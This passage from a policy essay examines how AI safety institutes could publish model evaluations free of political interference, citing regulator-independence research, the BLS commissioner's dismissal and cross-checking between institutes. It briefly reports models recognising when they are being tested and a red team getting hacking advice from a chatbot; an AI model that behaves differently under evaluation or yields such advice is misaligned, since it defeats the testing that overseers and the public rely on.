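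Both July assessments covered Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison. The later documents gave advice and did not report on particular models. Officials may have made exceptions for foreign models or temporarily relaxed the halt.

The administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views or censored answers, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna, citing press reports, complained that the latest assessments of these models no longer included this subject. The words "as appropriate" made it difficult to show that anyone had broken the instruction.

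Selective publication can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests ten domestic and ten foreign models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If officials let it publish only the foreign results, readers may conclude that domestic models are safer, although the institute found no difference.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Details could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test whose questions were public. The administration could also reasonably pause publication for a few weeks while it decided how to classify the new results. But these reasons do not explain why officials removed an announcement that companies had agreed to testing, since that was already public.

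The Kimi K3 report suggests that shared testing is one protection against a halt. Britain's AISI had helped to run the tests, so it could have published its own results if American officials had blocked the joint report. Shared testing would protect findings about American models less well, because the White House can ask their developers to exclude AISI.

### Rules that would protect a finding

#### A published testing policy

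A testing policy could state which models the institute will examine, which risks it will test for and who may change the plan. It might require a test of every new model from a developer whose previous model had completed half of the 32-step attack. Ministers could add tests, but only in writing, and could not remove a model from the list after testing had begun.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does a small part of this. In its trends report, it explained that it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to be the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. AISI also announced that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis after Moonshot released the model for download, so readers could later check whether it had.

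A policy that covered unreleased models would also show when an institute had lost access. Without waiting for a leak to Politico, AISI could have listed Mythos 5.1 in September as a model it had planned to test but could not. Developers might object that the list would reveal their launch plans, so the institute could publish each entry only after the model's release. The policy would need regular revision as models improved, which the institute could do openly once or twice a year.

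#### A duty to publish, with a security exception

A law could require the institute to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days of the model's release or the end of the test, whichever came later. The centre needed nine days for GLM-5.2, so this deadline would probably be practical, at least for simpler cases.

The exception should cover details that would help an attacker and leave the main result public. In the water-plant case, the institute could report that the model had broken into a simulated control system in about 3% of attempts but leave out the method. If publishing even that result was too dangerous, the institute could state that it had withheld a report on the model and give a date for reviewing the decision. A legislative committee with security clearance would receive the full report.

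A minister who wanted the launch to go ahead should not decide what falls under the exception. A judge or an independent reviewer with security clearance could decide instead, after hearing from the intelligence agencies. The reviewer might be too cautious, since people would blame her for releasing a clue that helped hackers but not for keeping a report secret. A fixed review date would limit this problem, because each report would then become public unless someone made a new case for secrecy.

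A legal duty to publish does not guarantee that results stay public. The law requires the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to post its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 the Pentagon removed them all from public view and limited access to people with a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

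Two members of Congress could cite a legal duty when they demanded an explanation, but Budd and Khanna could not do so for the AI centre. Even so, the duty did not keep the reports online or protect the office's staff. An AI institute's law would need to specify who could sue over a missing report, and the institute would need enough money to write its reports.

#### Advance notice without a veto

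Ministers have good reason to see a serious finding before the public does. If a model can attack water plants, ministers may have to warn the water companies and prepare for questions. A rule could give them the report five working days before publication, while leaving the final wording to the director. They could point out factual mistakes or ask the independent reviewer to withhold dangerous details, but only in writing.

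The developer should receive the technical findings earlier, because repairs may take weeks, and should have the same right to correct mistakes. Neither the developer nor the minister could delay publication by failing to reply.

Britain already has a similar rule for official statistics. Ministers can generally see them no more than 24 hours before publication, and statisticians decide what the release contains. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics largely stopped giving ministers early access, because critics feared that politicians were using the time to prepare a favourable account or leak the numbers. Ministers could misuse early sight of an AI report in the same way. But a notice period of several days is easier to justify for an AI report, because a minister who learns that hackers could break into water plants has more to do before publication than one who learns that unemployment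 has risen.

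## Whether independence makes an institute more credible

Good rules on testing and publication can stop a minister from rewriting the water-plant report, but the report will achieve little if readers do not believe it. An institute is credible to an audience to the extent that its findings change what that audience thinks. Credibility is different from accuracy, because people can ignore an honest institute or trust a compromised one.

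Reassuring findings require more trust than alarming ones. As Rost pointed out, tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that the ability is absent. If an institute reports that a model broke into a simulated water plant, the developer can repeat the attack. But if the institute reports finding nothing, readers must trust that the evaluators looked hard enough and that nobody cut anything from the report.

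Suppose that 40 of 200 new models can attack a water plant, and that an institute catches 38 of them without raising any false alarms. It issues 162 reassuring reports, of which two, or about 1%, are wrong. If ministers turn half of the 38 alarming findings into reassuring ones, readers receive 181 reassuring reports, of which 21, or about 12%, are wrong. The 19 remaining warnings are all correct. A government that wants good news therefore makes its institute's reassurances less believable, but not its warnings. The government may want bad news about a rival country's models, which gives readers more reason to doubt warnings about them.

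### What each audience would have to see

| Audience | What it can check for itself | What else it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether the attack works on their own model | Equally strict tests of their competitors, and no leaks of their secrets |
| Other governments | Findings on open-weight models | Full test records, and unwelcome reports about companies in the institute's own country |
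| Legislators | Little of the technical work | The first draft, the final version and the names of those who asked for changes |
| The public | Almost nothing | Simple signs, such as agreement between institutes or past warnings that proved right |

Majone (1998), in *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems*, observed that a government can sometimes force its own citizens to go along with a policy they do not find credible, but it cannot do this abroad. An institute without regulatory powers largely lacks this option at home too.

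Appointment rules should matter most to people who cannot check a finding themselves, but those people are also the least likely to know the rules.

### The argument for formal independence

The case for protecting an institute by law has four steps:

1. Governments sometimes have short-term reasons to soften or bury a finding.
2. The institute's audiences know this, so they discount its reports.
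3. Binding rules take away the government's power to interfere and so remove the suspicion.
4. People who believe the findings make better decisions.

The underlying theory comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why a government may be unable to keep a promise that it was wise to make. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, but once houses exist, protecting them is the sensible choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the promise fails because nothing binds the government later, not because the government is short-sighted. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

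They made the same point about inflation with a simple equation:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is a positive number. A government can push unemployment below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expect. Once people learn to expect the extra inflation, x equals xᵉ, and the country has higher inflation without any extra jobs.

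A minister who can soften reports has a similar problem. In January he promises to publish whatever the institute finds. In June the water-plant result arrives, and softening it would save the launch. Readers foresee this and discount every reassuring report, including the true ones. Softening reports therefore gains him little, but so would stopping, since nobody could see that he had stopped. A rule that took away his power to soften reports would make his own good news more believable.

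Majone applied this reasoning to regulators. Elected politicians have little incentive to adopt policies that succeed only after the next election, and one majority cannot bind the next. He cited historians who use this reasoning to explain why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. Once a company had built a water or power network, it could not move the network elsewhere, and city politicians could then impose harsh rules on the company. A developer that hands over an unreleased model takes a similar risk, because it may trust the current commerce secretary to protect its secrets but does not know who will succeed him.

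The argument has weak points. Governments do not always want to soften findings, since a minister who buried the water-plant result would take the blame for a later attack. Audiences may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes, and a better appointment rule would not reassure people who have never wondered who appoints AISI's director. Reich worried instead that people would read too much into narrow tests.

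Legal protection also works only if the government cannot easily cancel it. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) examined cases in which European governments took powers back from independent regulators, and found that EU law had done much to limit this. AISI could not rely on such outside enforcement, because the British Parliament can repeal any protection it grants. Yet British governments rarely took powers back, and Rangoni did not credit EU law for this, so something else must have restrained them.

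### Whether formal rules produce actual independence

If legal protection does not make a body freer in practice, well-informed audiences have no reason to trust it more. Researchers have tested whether legal protection has this effect on regulators, which have stronger powers than AI safety institutes but face similar political pressure.

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared regulators' formal independence with their independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) concluded from this work that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Across 16 European regulators, formal independence explained only about 5% of the variation in independence in practice, and the regression slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's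 competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

Sixteen regulators are too few to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval around that slope runs from about −0.55 to 1.3, so the data are consistent with anything from a harmful effect to a large benefit.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a much larger sample of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe interference directly, so they inferred it from how quickly chief executives turned over and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. They measured formal independence by legal provisions from Gilardi's index, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal.

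After allowing for differences between countries, Hanretty and Koop found that regulators with more legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation change in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice that effect, by far the largest in the study. Regulators were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before a government could punish them.

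The finding is less solid than it first appears. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the relationship appeared only after Hanretty and Koop accounted for the other influences. This may be because countries with fewer political checks tend to give regulators more protection on paper, as Gilardi had found, so the two influences partly cancel out. The effect also narrowly missed the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or 12 months of a change of government.

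Low turnover can also reflect obedience, though Hanretty and Koop argued that this was rare among the longest-serving heads. They found that governments seldom dismissed anyone openly, because heads resigned first or ministers declined to reappoint them. In 2000, a British government did not renew the term of the head of the Office of Fair Trading, and some observers thought the real reason was that he had refused politically motivated demands for inquiries. A single, non-renewable term might have helped him where a law against dismissal would not.

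These results suggest that a statute would help an AI institute somewhat, and would help more in countries where the government usually respects legal limits. They do not show that anyone would believe the institute more, because neither study measured belief.

A body that is free from ministers can also be wrong. In 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares of Wirecard, a German payments company, and filed a criminal complaint involving journalists who had questioned the company's accounts. Wirecard collapsed the following year after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Anyone who trusted BaFin's judgement because it was independent would have made a worse decision.

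### Evidence from central banks

Central banks offer more direct evidence about whether people believe independent institutions, because people's expectations affect prices. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, with no obvious loss of growth or employment. In 1992 Alex Cukierman and two colleagues found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were a better sign of high inflation.

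Hanretty and Koop described the research on whether independence improves policy outcomes as inconclusive. Countries whose voters hate inflation may pass laws to protect their central bank's independence and also elect governments that keep prices stable, in which case the laws would explain less of the price stability.

A better test of credibility is how many people lose their jobs when a central bank reduces inflation. If people believe the bank's promise to reduce it, they should settle for smaller wage and price rises sooner, and fewer should lose their jobs. Adam Posen, another economist, looked for this benefit in 17 rich countries in the 1990s and did not find it. Legal independence may have helped central banks to act but not made people more likely to believe them.

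That would be worse for an AI institute than for a central bank, because AISI can only persuade, whereas a central bank can raise interest rates whether or not people believe its forecasts.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics resembles an AI institute more closely, since it produces findings and regulates nobody. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. She had about two and a half years left of a four-year term, but the law did not limit a president's reasons for removing her.

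The bureau's staff kept publishing bad news. In September, with a career official as acting commissioner, they reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss. A separate count by the payroll company ADP also showed weak hiring. At the end of September the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, E. J. Antoni, who had strongly criticised the bureau.

The staff's working methods probably protected the figures better than McEntarfer's term of office did. Many people compile the numbers by published methods and release them on dates set in advance, so a new commissioner cannot easily change or delay a result without anyone noticing. An AI institute is more exposed to such interference because outsiders may not know that a report is due.

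It is much harder to tell how far the dismissal damaged public trust in the figures. The dismissal came on the same day as the bad jobs report, so movements in financial markets cannot show which event investors were reacting to. A comparison of public trust before and after would have to allow for the bureau's long-standing difficulty in getting people to answer its surveys, and for the government shutdown that autumn, which left a gap in the October data.

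Researchers could still test a prediction of the theory of credible commitment. If investors came to suspect political interference in job numbers, they should react less than before to surprisingly good numbers, but no less to bad ones.

### What surveys could add

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of appointment rules on trust in AI testing. Polls on whether governments, companies or independent experts should test AI cannot measure this effect, because some respondents may take "independent" to mean outside government and others may take it to mean free of industry money.

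A useful experiment would give everyone the same account of the water-plant test and randomly vary who appointed the director and whether a minister could dismiss her. Some participants would read a version that does not mention appointments, since most readers of a real report would know nothing about them. Half of each group would read a reassuring result and half an alarming one. To detect a rise in belief from 50% to 55% reliably, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group they compared.

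Such an experiment would measure only the public's first reaction. Developers and foreign governments have more time and expertise, and would probably care more about an institute's record.

### The case for closeness to government

Distance from government could also make an institute less credible, especially to the people who must act in an emergency. Evaluators who test whether a model could help build a weapon need to know what real attackers still lack, and much of that knowledge is secret. Intelligence agencies share it more readily with other parts of government than with an outside body. An institute without this knowledge might report a danger that security officials know to be trivial, or miss one they fear.

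Closeness to government can also bring an institute money and the attention of its leaders. Government backing for AISI had reached £360 million by May 2026, according to The Indian Express. When AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November, he responded by setting up a cabinet committee. The same letter from a more distant institute might have received only a reply from a junior official.

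Economic theory offers some support for this view. In a 1982 model, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an adviser can pass on more precise information when her aims are closer to those of the person she advises. If a prime minister knows that the institute's director shares his aims, he has less reason to suspect her of exaggerating when she warns him about water plants.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that only a government agency has the authority to bring everyone involved together and agree on how to measure AI's risks. It also called for Congress to establish the American institute by law and staff it with nonpartisan experts. An institute can therefore be part of the government and still have formal protection.

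The democratic argument is stronger. Stopping a launch could cost jobs or give a rival state an advantage, and evaluators have no mandate to weigh such things. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a director with a protected seven-year term. Majone's answer was to make independent bodies more accountable without reducing their independence. This works for an institute that only reports what it found, but it would work less well for one that could also block a model.

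Another objection is that independent bodies may no longer take a longer view than politicians. According to *The crisis of long-termism*, European Union institutions such as the Commission and the European Central Bank built their authority partly on the claim that they do, which looks increasingly outdated at a time of volatility and emergency government. An AI institute with three weeks to test a model is often doing emergency work too. But the case for its independence requires only that it be free to report how many attacks succeeded, not that it see further ahead than ministers.

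Closeness to government may make an institute more credible to some audiences and less credible to others. A prime minister has good reason to trust officials who see the same intelligence as he does, but a foreign government may suspect them of leaving out flaws that their own country's spies want to use. McBride feared that NIST could lose the reputation for neutrality it had earned over more than a century if it tested particular AI systems. He argued that interested parties would have clear incentives to influence the results.

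An example from Brookings partly answers him. Since 2017, NIST has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and it ranks the products by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, even though NIST is part of a cabinet department. But a president has less at stake in those tests than in a finding that could delay a leading American company's new model.

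### What AISI's standing rests on

AISI is the best evidence in favor of closeness. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, The Indian Express reported. AISI achieved this without a statute, a governing board or any formal protection for its director.

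The episode was a weak test of the institute's independence. Anthropic had already said that Mythos was dangerous, so a report that the model was good at hacking would not have embarrassed the company, and British ministers had no obvious reason to suppress it.

AISI's standing could come from its skill, its openness or the fact that ministers have so far left it alone. If skill is the main reason, people who can judge the work should trust AISI's private findings as much as its published ones. Its standing should also fall if its best evaluators leave, even if it keeps publishing as before. Developers can judge the work best because they receive findings that the public never sees. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and OpenAI's engineers didn't need to know Britain's appointment rules to be able to confirm that.

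If openness matters more, outsiders should give more weight to results they can reproduce than to conclusions AISI does not explain, even when the same team produced both. AISI has released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. Rost rated AISI's accountability "adequate", partly because of Inspect and AISI's published reports, but the EU AI Act's only "strained", although the Act is binding law. These are one analyst's ratings, and he made them before the AI Office gained its main enforcement powers in August 2026. He also noted a gap in AISI's openness, which is that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access.

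Only a conflict between AISI's findings and the government's interests would show whether ministers refrain from interfering. For example, AISI might find a serious flaw in a model that the government had just bought for hospitals, or in one from a company about to build data centres in Britain. If AISI published the result in full and its director kept her job, outsiders would have good evidence of independence, but if it published nothing, they might never learn that it had tested the model.

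The halt in American publication in June 2026 allows a rough test of whether credibility depends on skill alone, because the US centre's staff presumably did not become less skilled that month. If businesses and foreign governments gave less weight to the centre's July reports on Chinese models than to its earlier ones, skill alone could not explain its credibility. The test could not separate the effect of openness from that of restraint, though, because the halt affected both.

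For now, AISI's skill and openness are enough to explain its credibility, but nobody outside government knows how much that credibility depends on ministers choosing not to interfere. This uncertainty is an argument for legal protection, because without that protection AISI's audiences would find out only after a minister had interfered.

### Checking by a second institute

A second institute could reduce the need to trust either government. In *The New European Agencies* (1997), Majone argued for networks of public bodies. He said that information changes behaviour only if people find it credible, and that credibility depends on reputation. In his view, an agency in an international network has more reason to resist political pressure, because giving in would damage its reputation among its peers and make them less willing to cooperate. According to Hanretty and Koop's summary, Maggetti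 found that regulators in European networks tended to be more independent in practice, which fits Majone's argument. But regulators that were already independent may have found it easier to join.

The benefit depends on whether the two governments want the same thing. Suppose institutes in two countries both find the water-plant problem, and each government would suppress such a finding half the time. If the governments decide separately, both will suppress it only a quarter of the time, so the public's chance of hearing the warning rises from 50% to 75%. If they always make the same decision, the chance stays at 50%. Britain and the United States might both want an American model to launch on time, Britain because of the data centres and the United States because of its lead in AI.

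Agreement between rival countries would be more convincing. China has its own institute, and few people would dismiss a finding that American and Chinese evaluators had reached separately. But American developers are unlikely to give China an unreleased model, so this check would work only for models that anyone can download.

In a joint test, each institute can learn from the other's specialists, but the two must normally agree on a report, which lets either government delay it or argue for milder wording. Separate tests are a better check on interference. Each institute could send its results to a third institute before seeing the other's, so that neither could quietly adjust its findings afterwards.

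Honest institutes would still sometimes disagree by chance. If two institutes each attempted the water-plant attack 100 times, there would be about a 9% chance that only one saw it succeed. Both would need to publish how many attempts they made, or readers could mistake chance for political interference.

Two institutes could also agree and both be wrong. If they used the same tests, they would share any mistakes in them, including those caused by models recognising that they are being tested. Rost cited research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy. A second institute adds most when it designs its own tests, though this makes it harder to work out why two results differ.

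Governments have already built part of the necessary network. The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In early 2026, however, Rost wrote that the country had withdrawn from its commitments to joint testing and that the network's coordinating role was increasingly nominal. The United States and Britain still tested Kimi K3 together that July, but it was a Chinese model that neither government had a reason to protect.

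Reassuring findings about unreleased American models are therefore the hardest to cross-check, even though readers most need a second opinion on them. Developers could promise in their access agreements to give a second institute the same version of a model at the same time, but the US government could still overrule them.
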